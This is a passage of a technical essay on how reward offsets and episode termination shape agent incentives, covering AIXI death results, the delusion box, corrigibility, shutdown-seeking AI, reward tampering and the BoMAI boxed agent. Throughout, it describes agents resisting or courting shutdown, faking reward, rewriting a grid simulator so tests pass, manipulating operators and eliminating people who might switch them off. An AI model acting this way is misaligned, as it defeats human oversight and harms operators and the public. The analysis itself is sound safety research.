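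The agent collects this added reward whatever it does, so the best policy stays the best by the same margin. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves the same fact in terms of values. Adding $(1-\gamma)c$ to each reward raises the value of every state and action by $c$, so the differences between values don't change.

If the agent stops after $T$ steps, the sum stops too, and the agent gains only

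$$\frac{c\,(1-\gamma^T)}{1-\gamma}$$

or simply $cT$ without discounting. This is harmless when $T$ is the same for every policy, for instance when a clock ends each run. When the agent's actions affect $T$, a positive constant pays the agent for lasting longer and a negative one charges it. With $c = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that stops after one step gains 1, one that stops after ten steps gains about 6.5, and one that never stops gains 10.

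Designers often use this on purpose. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto mention a robot that loses a point for every step it spends in a maze, which encourages it to escape quickly. If the robot instead got 1 for escaping and 0 for everything else, without discounting, every escape would total 1 and it would have no reason to hurry. They also describe a cart that balances a pole and can earn a point for every step until the pole falls. The constant is positive here because the designers want a longer run.

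A designer who wants to add a constant $c$ to the reward at every step without affecting how long the agent keeps running has to adjust the reward for stopping. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that giving each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ does not change which policies are best. A constant reward is the special case in which all states have the same potential. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), tasks that end need an extra condition, and a potential of zero in every terminal state is sufficient. For a constant reward, this means adding a final reward of $\gamma c/(1-\gamma)$ when the agent stops, which equals what it would have collected from the constant by continuing forever. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the final reward is $9c$. If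 $c$ is negative, the final reward is a penalty equal to the ones the agent avoids by stopping, so it no longer gains anything by stopping to avoid them.

### A run of 100 steps

Suppose an agent's run lasts 100 steps and it starts 20 steps from a goal. It gets −1 for each step it spends away from the goal and 0 for each step at the goal, and rewards are not discounted. Going to the goal and staying there totals −20, and wandering for the whole run totals −100. The agent can also take an exit that ends the run after one step, for a total of −1. Exiting therefore gives the highest total, even though the designers wanted the agent to reach the goal.

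Now add $c$ to the reward at every step. The first two policies gain $100c$ and the exit gains only $c$. The exit therefore wins as long as

$$-1 + c > -20 + 100c$$

which holds when $c$ is below 19/99, or about 0.19. The 19 is the difference between the two totals, and the 99 is the difference between the two lengths.

| Constant added per step | Go to the goal | Wander | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
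| 0 | −20 | −100 | −1 |
| 0.1 | −10 | −90 | −0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −80 | −0.8 |
| 1 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Reaching the goal earns 80 more than wandering in every row. So if the designers remove the exit, the agent goes to the goal whether they add 1 to the rewards, subtract 50 or leave them unchanged.

At $c = 0.2$ the agent still loses 0.8 on each of its first 20 steps, but it makes the trip because 80 steps at the goal offset the loss. So an agent can keep going even when some of its rewards are negative. Discounting makes it less willing to make the trip, because the steps at the goal are far away. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, it prefers the exit until $c$ reaches about 0.87. All this assumes that the agent knows where the goal is. An agent that has only ever wandered compares the exit with wandering, and will prefer the exit until $c$ reaches 1.

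### Game-playing agents that quit

That last case seems to be what happened to a simulated wolf that became famous on the Chinese internet. As ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* recounts, the wolf earned 10 for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a boulder, which killed it, and lost 0.1 for every second it took. The researchers trained it for 20,000 iterations and noticed that it was getting worse at catching sheep. It had learned to run into the boulder. (Many readers recognised their own working lives.)

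Under these rewards, a wolf that hunts badly does better by hitting the boulder. Suppose a run lasts 20 seconds and the boulder is two seconds away. A wolf that catches nothing scores −2, and one that goes for the boulder scores −1.2. But a wolf that caught a sheep in one run out of ten would average about −1, which is better than hitting the boulder. The reward function therefore favoured hunting, at least for a wolf with some skill. Sdust, one of the designers, blamed too little training, and with more iterations the wolf learned to catch sheep. An agent can quit because its value estimates are too low, even when quitting isn't the best policy.

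An agent can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping a game from ending. The games website Kotaku describes a Tetris program that avoided losing by pausing the game just before the last piece would have filled the screen.

The clearest evidence that the constant itself causes such behaviour comes from imitation learning, where an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. In one popular method, a classifier estimates the probability $D$ that a move came from the expert, and the agent earns more reward for moves with a higher $D$. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, point out that two standard ways of turning $D$ into a reward have fixed signs. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, so it rewards the agent for staying in the run whatever it does there, while $\log D$ is never positive and so penalises every step.

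In their example of the positive version, an expert walks from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, which ends the run. With a fully trained classifier, the two moves earn rewards of about 0.30 and 0.48. Going back from state 2 to state 1 earns almost nothing, since the expert never does it, but it lets the agent earn the 0.30 again. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the total discounted reward is about 0.77 for the expert's route and 1.06 for the route with one detour, so the agent does better by taking the detour than by copying the expert exactly.

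Kostrikov and colleagues also tested Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an untrained classifier that always output 0.5. Every step therefore gave the same positive reward, and the agent learned nothing from the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's score, because staying upright is a large part of the task. On a robot-arm task where speed mattered, the positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

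Their remedy is to treat the end of a run as a state with its own learned reward, instead of an automatic zero. If experts usually finish early, finishing early then increases the agent's return. The return after the end is $\gamma r/(1-\gamma)$, where $r$ is the learned reward. This return has the same form as the reward for leaving described above. Computing it directly from the formula was much less stable in practice than learning it step by step. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a problem with this remedy when a task can end in several ways. If most of the expected reward comes from having finished, the agent may fail to distinguish finishing the job from ending the run some other way.

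It is fairly easy to check an algorithm for this bias. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes two tiny environments in which the agent can either move back and forth between two states or end the run. Every reward is +1 in one environment and −1 in the other. An algorithm that is biased towards stopping does well when the rewards are −1 and badly when they are +1, so a good score in only one environment is little evidence that the algorithm is unbiased.

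Even with the right sign, a constant of the wrong size can hinder learning. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) compares bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 for each step that a simulated walker hasn't fallen over, and excludes the bonus from the scores. A bonus of 1 worked best by a wide margin. With 0 the agent had trouble discovering how to walk, and with 5 it collected the bonus and neglected the rest of its reward.

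### Death as missing probability

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study the same effect in AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward maximiser with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and gives simpler ones more weight. No computer can run AIXI, but people can prove results about it.

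The probabilities AIXI assigns to its next observation may add up to less than 1. After some action, it might give one observation a probability of 0.5 and the only other possible observation 0.3. This happens because some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify and remove all such programs. Martin and colleagues propose that the missing 0.2 is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that it sees nothing more and does nothing more. The agent is just a policy, so it can't act without a new observation.

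One could instead model death as a state the agent never leaves, with a fixed reward in every later step. Martin and colleagues prove that the two models give every policy the same value if that reward is 0. The value is a sum of rewards weighted by their probabilities. Missing probability adds no terms to this sum, and a reward of 0 adds only zeros. So an agent can behave as though death had a reward of 0 even if nobody specified one.

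Two theorems apply to an agent that knows its true environment. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, provided some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The proofs only compare the value of death, which is 0, with a value above or below it. Shifting rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 can therefore turn death from the worst outcome into the best. The effect disappears if the designers include an explicit death state in the model and shift its reward along with the others.

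These theorems cover only certain death. When death is only possible, the agent's choice depends on the sizes of the rewards and the risk. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example it calls a "perilous" environment. Action 1 is safe and always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but has a one-half chance of ending the agent's operation before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1 and always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action. If the designers subtract 0.6 from both rewards, both stay positive, but the safe policy's value falls to 0.4 and the risky one's to about 0.47. The agent then chooses the risky action, with a one-half chance of death at every step.

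Wyeth and Hutter doubt that missing probability should count as death, and they aren't aware of strong arguments that it tends to coincide with a real chance of dying. A hypothesis that stops making predictions may just be a poor one, in which case the missing probability represents ignorance about what happens next. Wyeth and Hutter consider an agent that handles this ignorance by assuming the worst. If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst case is a reward of 0 forever, and the agent values every policy as before. In the perilous environment, however, the lowest possible reward is 1, so the worst case after a risky action is a reward of 1 per step forever. The agent then values the risky policy at 4/3 and prefers it.

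For such an agent, adding a constant to the rewards has no effect, because the worst case shifts by the same amount as everything else. Negative rewards wouldn't make it seek out missing probability either, because it would expect that probability to bring the most negative reward forever. Wyeth and Hutter don't claim that ignorance justifies this much pessimism, and they call their analysis exploratory. Still, it suggests that the result about agents seeking death depends on what zero means in the model. In an actual training program, that depends on whether the code that handles the end of a run adds later rewards.

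### Why a survivor grows confident

AIXI doesn't know its environment and has to learn how dangerous that environment is. It learns this badly because it never observes its own death.

Suppose an agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses. In one, every step carries a 10 per cent chance of death. In the other, the agent never dies, and all other predictions are the same. If the agent survives ten steps, the odds on the dangerous hypothesis fall to $0.9^{10}$, and its probability drops from one half to about 26 per cent. After fifty steps, the probability is about half a per cent, so a surviving agent is almost sure there was never any danger, even if the danger was real and only about one agent in 200 survives that long.

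The agent is right to treat its survival as evidence that its world is safe, since survival is more likely in a safe world. But the strongest evidence of danger would be its own death, and it can't update on that. Martin and colleagues prove that surviving can never raise the odds of the true, risky environment against its safe counterpart. They also prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, given the actions it takes, tends to zero whatever the true risk is.

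This doesn't make AIXI believe it is immortal. If one action is safe and the other is jumping off a cliff, AIXI never jumps, so the hypotheses that the jump is fatal and that it is harmless both predict exactly what AIXI sees, and their relative odds don't change. AIXI continues to believe that the cliff might kill it. An agent becomes convinced that such risks are safe only if it keeps taking them and surviving.

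### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) considers an agent that can also fake its own reward. Everything the agent observes, including its reward, passes through a "delusion box" between it and the world. Each action has two parts, one for the world and one that is a small program for the box. At first the box passes everything on unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace every reward with 1, the maximum.

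An agent that is certain that it has such a box will use it. One that isn't has to weigh the chances. Let $p$ be its probability that the box exists, and $r$ the average reward it expects if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Trying the box is worth at least $p$, since it pays 1 if it works. Leaving it alone is worth at most $p\,r + (1-p)$, which generously assumes a reward of 1 in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

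$$p > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

An agent that averages a reward of 0.5 through ordinary behaviour will use the box once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists, while one that averages 0.9 needs to be about 91 per cent sure. These figures are upper limits because of the generous assumption, and most agents would try the box when less sure. A designer can raise the threshold by increasing the reward for ordinary behaviour, but not above 100 per cent, so an agent that has explored enough to be nearly certain will use the box unless it already gets the maximum reward.

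Ring and Orseau argue that agents trying to reach a set goal or predict their observations would also use the box. They argue that an agent trying to learn as much as possible about its environment would not, because it learns nothing from a message it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau then make it possible for the agent to die by putting its program inside the world, where other things can overwrite it. For comparison, they introduce a pure survival agent, which gets a reward of 1 for each step on which its original program is intact and 0 otherwise. In their special case, the program can only be the original or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to a reward of 0. The original agent sets the box to a reward of 1, so it gets 1 exactly when its program is intact. This is the same rule as the survival agent's, so the two behave identically if both know the environment.

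This agent stays alert, unlike the human drug user to whom Ring and Orseau compare it. It only has to fake the reward and can let all other information through, so it can still watch for threats. An agent whose goal is to predict its observations has to replace them with something predictable, so it would not see whatever might overwrite it.

They present this as an argument from a simple case and expect it to hold more widely "under reasonable circumstances". It depends on where zero is, because faking the reward makes an agent want to survive only if the faked reward is better than what it gets after it has stopped. If rewards ran from −1 to 0, the best the box could show would be 0, the same as the simpleton gets, and the agent would be indifferent to being overwritten. The chess agent is likewise indifferent to shutting down after its designers' subtraction, because shutting down and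 giving itself the top score on every move are now both worth 0.

### Ending oneself and being shut down

A chess agent whose interface has no shutdown command can't end its own operation, but the people who run it can still unplug it. Their decision depends partly on what they see it do, so such an agent may still have a good deal of influence over when it stops.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) models a harmless case in which an outside party may end a run because of what the agent has done so far. The agent has no action for quitting. It learns how its behaviour affects the risk of termination and keeps its runs going for longer, because longer runs collect more reward. If it does this by driving more carefully, everyone benefits, but the same incentive would also favour hiding a mistake from the person who can end the run.

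*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) proves that an agent can have an incentive either to prevent its own shutdown or to cause it. The agent in the paper acts once, then its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and then it acts again. It scores the outcome by one rule if they press the button and by another if they don't. If the score for shutting down is too low, the agent will choose an otherwise worse first action to make a press less likely, and if the score is too high, it will do so to make a press more likely.

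Shutting down is worth 0 reward, so the constant added to the reward changes only the value of continuing to run. Suppose the programmers press the shutdown button half the time. The agent can interfere to lower this to one time in ten or raise it to nine in ten, and it loses 1 unit of reward for interfering only if it keeps running. If continued operation is worth more than 2.25, the agent makes the press less likely. If it's worth less than −0.25, the agent makes the press more likely. Between those values, the agent doesn't interfere. The less reward it loses by interfering, the narrower this range becomes.

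Soares and colleagues consider an agent that wants to be shut down potentially very dangerous. The programmers have a button to stop an agent that misbehaves. If the agent wants them to press the button and can't press it itself, it has a reason to misbehave, and might deliberately cause harm until they do.

One might hope to set the two scores exactly equal, so that the agent doesn't care. Soares and colleagues try this, but none of the proposals they examine meets all of their requirements. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves further theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even at a cost. The abstract of an earlier version of *The Shutdown Problem* adds that more patient agents will pay more to do so. Discounting shows why. Half a point per step forever is worth 5 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 50 when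 it is 0.99, so the second agent has ten times as much at stake in the button. (Whether a learning agent comes to resist interruptions at all also depends on how it updates its value estimates.)

### Self-termination as a safeguard

Martin and colleagues suggest using the preference for death as a "tripwire". An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself until it was a threat. Other tripwires need somebody to describe which behaviour should trigger them, and a clever agent may find a way around that description, but an agent with negative rewards has an incentive to trigger this one.

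The idea has some merit. As the 100-step example shows, adding a negative constant to every reward doesn't change how the agent ranks its options while it cannot end its own operation. In theory, the designers could make all its rewards negative and still train it to do useful work just as well.

But although nobody had to write down a condition for stopping, the difficulty of the exit now determines when the agent stops. If the exit is easy to find, the agent quits before it has done anything useful. If it's very hard to find, the agent may become dangerous well before it finds it. The agent will also spend effort searching. After the designers' subtraction, the chess agent expects −7 from playing on, and would search for up to eleven moves, with a penalty of 1 for each, to reach a command that ends the game. If it tries a method that works only some of the time and survives, it will conclude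 that the method probably doesn't work.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, have developed the idea furthest. They propose building an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, and putting barriers in its way. The shutdown button might be in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and the operators would open it in exchange for completed tasks. An AI that learned to hack would use the skill to switch itself off. They also expect that such an AI would not keep checking whether it had succeeded, since it couldn't do so after shutting down. An AI that has to make a thousand paperclips can never be quite certain that it has, so it may keep counting and making spares.

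Goldstein and Robinson suggest training the AI with a large reward for each press of a shutdown button, but note that it might come to care about the button instead of the shutdown. Caring about the button would be correct for a reward maximiser. If each press gives a reward of 1 and shuts the agent down, the agent can collect only 1. If it first disconnects the button, it can then press it forever, for a discounted total of 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. So a reward for shutting down also gives the agent a reason to sabotage the shutdown. Negative rewards on every step avoid this, since pressing a disconnected button doesn't stop them, and Goldstein and Robinson mention Martin and colleagues' scheme as a possible solution.

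Critics object that such an AI would manipulate people into shutting it down. They reply that the barriers to shutdown have to make honest work the easiest way for the AI to get switched off. If it makes disturbing pictures instead, the operators could give it a "slow shutdown", cutting its computing power until it can do no more harm but is still running. If this fails, the AI has only switched itself off, so the operators can fix the flaw in the next version.

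This works when the AI reaches the shutdown button first. It doesn't help if frightening its operators into shutting it down is easier, and the AI can do serious damage in the process. A more capable AI may get past the barriers around the button, and Goldstein and Robinson rely on this, because it should then switch itself off. But stronger barriers also give the AI more reason to threaten people instead. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that the AI may resist attempts to remove its goal of shutting down, because losing the goal would make it less likely to be achieved.

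Martin and colleagues warn that a suicidal agent is a safety risk, and that a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself is hard to design. An agent that receives negative reward at every step and has a harmless off switch within reach will probably use it. If the designers remove the switch but leave the rewards negative, the agent can stop operating only by getting someone else to shut it down.

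## What a reward maximiser pursues when it can neither change its reward nor stop

If the designers delete the chess interface's commands for replacing the scoring rule and shutting down the agent, the agent plays to win. It does so whether or not they subtract 1 from every reward, because the subtraction lowers the total reward from every way of playing by the same amount.

### The argument in three premises

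The chess case is an instance of a general argument:

1. The agent picks the actions with the highest expected return.
2. Nothing it does affects the reward function.
3. Nothing it does affects how long it runs.

It follows that the agent ranks its actions only by how a fixed reward function scores the states they lead to. For a policy $\pi$, let $d_\pi(s)$ be the number of steps the agent can expect to spend in state $s$, with later steps counted for less. Its expected return is then

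$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, R(s)$$

The agent can't affect the reward function, so $R$ is the same for every policy. It also can't affect how long it runs, so the values $d_\pi(s)$ add up to the same total for every policy, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$ if the agent never stops. Policies therefore differ only in how they divide a fixed amount of time among the states.

For such an agent, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the order of the policies, and neither does multiplying every reward by a positive number. So it makes no difference whether the rewards are large or small, or whether they are positive or negative. An agent that gets −1,000 for an ordinary move and −999 for a win plays the same chess as one that gets 0 and 1. (Reversing the order is another matter. An agent that gets 0 for an ordinary move and −1 for a win will try not to win.)

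The relative sizes of the rewards still matter. Suppose the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the agent can either take a draw or gamble on an even chance of winning or losing. It gambles if the reward for a draw is 0.2 and takes the draw if that reward is 0.8. Rescaling all the rewards together can't turn one of these agents into the other.

For an agent that meets all three premises, maximising reward and bringing about the states its reward function scores highly are the same behaviour. They differ only when the agent can get the reward without bringing about those states, or can change how long it goes on collecting reward.

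| | Can end its operation | Cannot end its operation |
|---|---|---|
| Can alter its reward | Sets the reward to its maximum, and keeps running if that maximum is above 0 | Sets the reward to its maximum, and prevents anyone from changing it back |
| Cannot alter its reward | Keeps running if the best return it can get is above 0, and stops if it is below 0 | Brings about the states that the reward function scores highest |

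These predictions assume that the agent knows its options and can use them easily, and that stopping counts as 0. With its original rewards, the chess agent types the replacement command whenever it can and otherwise plays chess. After the designers' subtraction, an agent without that command plays chess only if it cannot shut down. The position of zero affects the predictions only in the left-hand column, as the results on survival and shutdown would suggest.

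### What "cannot" has to cover

A fixed reward function still depends on the information that reaches it. In the version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid with fake diamonds, the agent never changes the function. The argument still applies, because a view full of fake diamonds is one of the states the function scores highly. The conclusion is therefore reassuring only if the agent also cannot falsify the function's input.

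Everitt and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent that shares a camera with its reward function has some reason not to falsify its inputs, since it may need an accurate picture to earn more reward. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can blind that one and keep its own view clear. They also explain that designers generally can't enforce the second premise by writing a penalty for tampering into the reward function, because the penalty no longer applies once the function has been replaced.

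To rule out feedback tampering, the designers could freeze the reward function, but then they couldn't correct their own mistakes either.

When the reward is a person's rating, the assumption that the agent cannot change its reward can't strictly hold, because the person has to read the agent's answers to rate them. At most, the designers can ask that the answers affect the rating only through their quality. It is hard to tell whether this condition is met, since a persuasive argument may raise the rating by informing the rater or by misleading them.

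The third premise fails if people would unplug a program that behaves oddly, and then it matters again whether the rewards are positive or negative. The premise holds if a clock ends every run and the agent can't affect the clock. Even then, people can interfere with the agent without stopping it, for instance by disconnecting the chess program from its opponents.

### A reward function that nobody can correct

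Without the user and the squares that hold the settings, nothing in the original rocks-and-diamonds grid can change the reward function. It still gives +1 for each rock in the goal area and −1 for a diamond. The agent pushes both rocks into the goal area and leaves the diamond outside. It then receives 2 on every step for as long as it runs, while the function the designers intended would give −2.

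By the designers' standard, this can be worse than tampering. An agent that could flip the settings would also have fetched the diamond, and if the goal area has room for all three objects, the intended reward function would give that result −1 per step. Everitt and colleagues note that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

Gaming of the kind the boat did in the lagoon remains possible for the same reason.

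The agent also keeps most of its reasons to acquire resources. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) summarises Omohundro's argument that an agent with a goal will probably pursue power, meaning a position from which it is easier to achieve arbitrary goals. Taking control of the reward is only one use of power. A chess agent that can't control its reward could still use more computers to look further ahead, and could benefit from stopping anyone who might cut off its supply of games.

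### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that a fixed reward function becomes dangerous once the agent is capable enough. They call a reward function consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent produced them. Designers give the agent a fixed proxy for their preferences, which are too complex to write down. The agent then learns about the world and picks the policy that is best by the proxy.

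Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of two kinds of result. The first is what happens when an untrained neural network controls a humanoid robot, which falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The second is what could happen when a superintelligent robot uses an untrained network as its reward function. It could pursue an arbitrary goal with great skill, and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

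Their main theorem gives the least information about the designers' preferences that a proxy must carry to keep the expected result above the threshold:

$$I \ \ge\ \frac{1}{p}\; D\!\left(V^\dagger \,\middle\|\, \bar V + \bar\sigma/2\right)$$

Here $I$ is the information in bits and $V^\dagger$ is the threshold, on a scale where the best outcome scores 1. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true score when the agent skilfully pursues an arbitrary goal. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin tosses, which measures how far apart their probabilities are. $p$ is the highest average chance, over the environments the agent might be in, of producing any one particular outcome on purpose.

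If $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.001, then $D$ is about 4 bits, and if $p$ is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. The bound divides $D$ by $p$ because naming a safe outcome doesn't help if the agent can't reach it, so in effect the designers need a list of safe outcomes long enough to include one it can reach.

Four million bits is half a megabyte, but Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to require far more. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. In the example above, $D$ grows by only half a bit each time $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ halves, so it can reach terabytes only if acceptable outcomes are an extremely small share of all the possible ones.

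The assumption most open to doubt is that the designers' score for each outcome is independent of their score for every other. Under this assumption, an agent that learns a blackout on Monday is bad can't infer anything about a blackout on Tuesday. Real preferences have much more structure, so a short description can rule out many outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same score. They argue that the designers would still need a prohibitive amount of information, but this version treats the groups as unrelated to each other. How much the theorem implies about human preferences therefore depends on how much structure those preferences have, which remains an open question.

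Their example of a catastrophe doesn't depend on a theorem. A coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on having few outages and on passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. An agent that couldn't influence its reward would have to leave the simulator alone, since the test results feed the reward function. It could still loosen the thresholds if the tests didn't catch this, which would bring the grid closer to a real blackout.

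A less capable agent can do better. Marklund and colleagues consider an agent that maximises $\lambda$ times its expected proxy reward, minus a penalty for departing from the best policies available without any information. They prove that, under a mild condition, some proxy and some value of $\lambda$ will improve on those policies, however little information the designers can convey. They call this "Goldilocks' Law". The proof does not show how to find a good $\lambda$. The scale of the rewards does matter for this agent, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten, and makes the agent optimise harder.

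The other remedy they suggest is to keep updating the proxy while the agent runs, so that the designers needn't get everything right in advance. But if people base those updates on what they see the agent do, the agent can influence the proxy.

### A sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, let a person choose the reward but try to ensure that the agent gains nothing from power over the outside world. Their agent, BoMAI ("boxed myopic artificial intelligence"), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step.

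BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then all its rewards for that episode are fixed. So even if it knew exactly how to take over the world and control its own reward from then on, it would gain nothing by doing so, unlike an ordinary reward maximiser.

BoMAI differs from the agent in the central argument because its answers can affect when the operator leaves. Its rewards are never negative and are 0 once the operator leaves, so it does best if the operator stays. Wei Dai gives an example in the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the forum post in which Cohen presented an early version of the design. The operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they call for emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, BoMAI will answer no, because otherwise the operator would leave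 and it would get nothing for the rest of the episode. With rewards between −1 and 0, it would have the opposite incentive and might try to make the operator leave.

#### What BoMAI has to learn

The causal argument about the room shows that outside power is useless to BoMAI, but BoMAI also has to believe this, and it starts out knowing nothing about its situation. It considers a huge number of models of the world and acts on the most probable one. It hands control to a human mentor for some episodes, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, it relies on the mentor less and less. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, to within any margin, however small.

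BoMAI also comes to predict the results of its own behaviour accurately, but this is not enough to show which model of its reward is right. The reward could be the number the operator types or the number stored in the computer's memory, and both models make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory. If BoMAI believes the second model, it may see some benefit in tricking the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes the stored number.

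To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues bias BoMAI toward models that need little memory to simulate an episode. Each additional memory cell multiplies a model's initial weight by $\beta$, a number below 1. With $\beta$ at 0.5, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of about a thousand. A model can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, and in such a model BoMAI can't gain anything by influencing that world. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI will eventually use only models in which outside events can't affect the current episode's rewards, with a probability that approaches 1 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

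The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model without this property needs more memory than the true one. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard and found that memory use increased with the size of the environment. They also assume that the true model of the world is among those BoMAI considers, which makes the set far too large for the algorithm to run in practice. Finally, they assume that the room leaks no information and that nobody tampers with the computer.

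The guarantee still covers only BoMAI's eventual behaviour. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) offer only an informal argument about the period before that in the conference version of the paper. They expect BoMAI to learn early on that an open door means no more reward. This should happen long before it could form elaborate plans about the outside world, because it never observes that world directly.

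#### The operator inside the room

The design doesn't protect the operator from BoMAI. Dai asked whether BoMAI would hack the operator's mind, if it could, to get the maximum reward, and Cohen agreed that there was no guarantee about what would happen to the operator. Dai thought that if the episodes and answers were long enough, the best strategy was more than 90 per cent likely to be hypnosis or something similar, such as persuading the operator to adopt a worldview that called for generous rewards.

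The operator might then leave and spread these ideas. Cohen replied that BoMAI would have no reason to select ideas for their effect outside the room, so any disaster would be accidental. Cohen also suggested dividing the room in two, so that a second operator could watch the first and end the episode at any sign of hypnosis. Dai doubted that this kind of trial and error was safe, because each attempt to block one form of manipulation risks producing a catastrophic one.

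Cohen and colleagues also consider a more direct approach, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside its room unless it gets a high reward. They don't consider this extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can act on the outside world only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving and then doing nothing. They accept that BoMAI will try to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. So the room may remove the incentive to seize power outside, but the agent can still influence its reward through the operator.

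### The Lebowski theorem

All these designs try to keep the agent from getting at its reward. This could be a mistake, according to a line of argument that begins with a joke. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had imagined an AI that turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories. *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a blog post, quotes the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach's tongue-in-cheek answer that no superintelligent AI would "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". Bach named the "theorem" after the film *The Big Lebowski*, whose hero avoids effort. Stanisław Lem's 1971 novel *The Futurological Congress* contains a similar idea, that a smart enough machine first considers whether it would be easier to do its task or to find a way out of it.

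Bach's claim is not a mathematical theorem, and it doesn't hold for the AI it was aimed at. A paperclip maximiser that judges the future by its present goal won't rewrite that goal, however easy that would be.

The claim is closer to the truth for an agent that maximises whatever reward it receives. But even this agent chooses by comparing returns, so a task's difficulty matters only if it delays the reward or puts it at risk. For the chess agent that needed twelve moves to find the replacement command, playing chess gave the higher return. If taking over a thousand computers had given a higher return still, that would have been the better choice.

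### Hackable rewards as a safety valve

If Bach is roughly right, a reward that the agent can hack might act as a safeguard by stopping it from becoming superintelligent. An AI system would become superintelligent only through a long process of training and improvement. At some point in that process, tampering with its reward would become easier than getting smarter, so it would tamper and stop improving. Safety research that makes tampering harder, or makes AI systems uninterested in it, would remove this safeguard. The system could then keep improving until it was clever enough to get around the remaining defences. On this argument, moderate progress in AI safety could be more dangerous than very little.

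An agent whose reward is already at the maximum can still lose future reward if it is shut down. Suppose it receives 1 on every step, with $\gamma$ at 0.99, and on each step there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody will shut it down. Its expected return is about 50. Getting rid of the people who might shut it down would remove that risk and roughly double its expected return, to 100. Cohen and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an agent takes over the world and neutralises every intelligent threat, including people, so that it can keep its reward at the maximum for the rest of its life.

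A short-sighted agent has much less reason to do this. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, removing the same risk raises its return only from 1.98 to 2. It might well leave its operators alone, particularly if fighting them meant giving up some reward now.

If the agent uses its present predictions to decide whether to tamper with them, it will see that making itself expect to survive whatever happens wouldn't make survival any more likely. The change might also leave it less able to notice real threats.

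The valve would work if the agent couldn't affect how long it ran and could set its reward to the maximum once, in a way nobody could ever undo. Every action would then have the same return, so the agent would have no reason to take over anything. Building such a system seems no easier than preventing the tampering, and the system would be useless.

Leaving rewards hackable would probably not hold back AI development for long. Developers want AI systems that do some work, so if a system tampered with its reward, they would turn it off, secure whatever it had exploited, and try another design. They would do this even if safety researchers didn't work on the problem.

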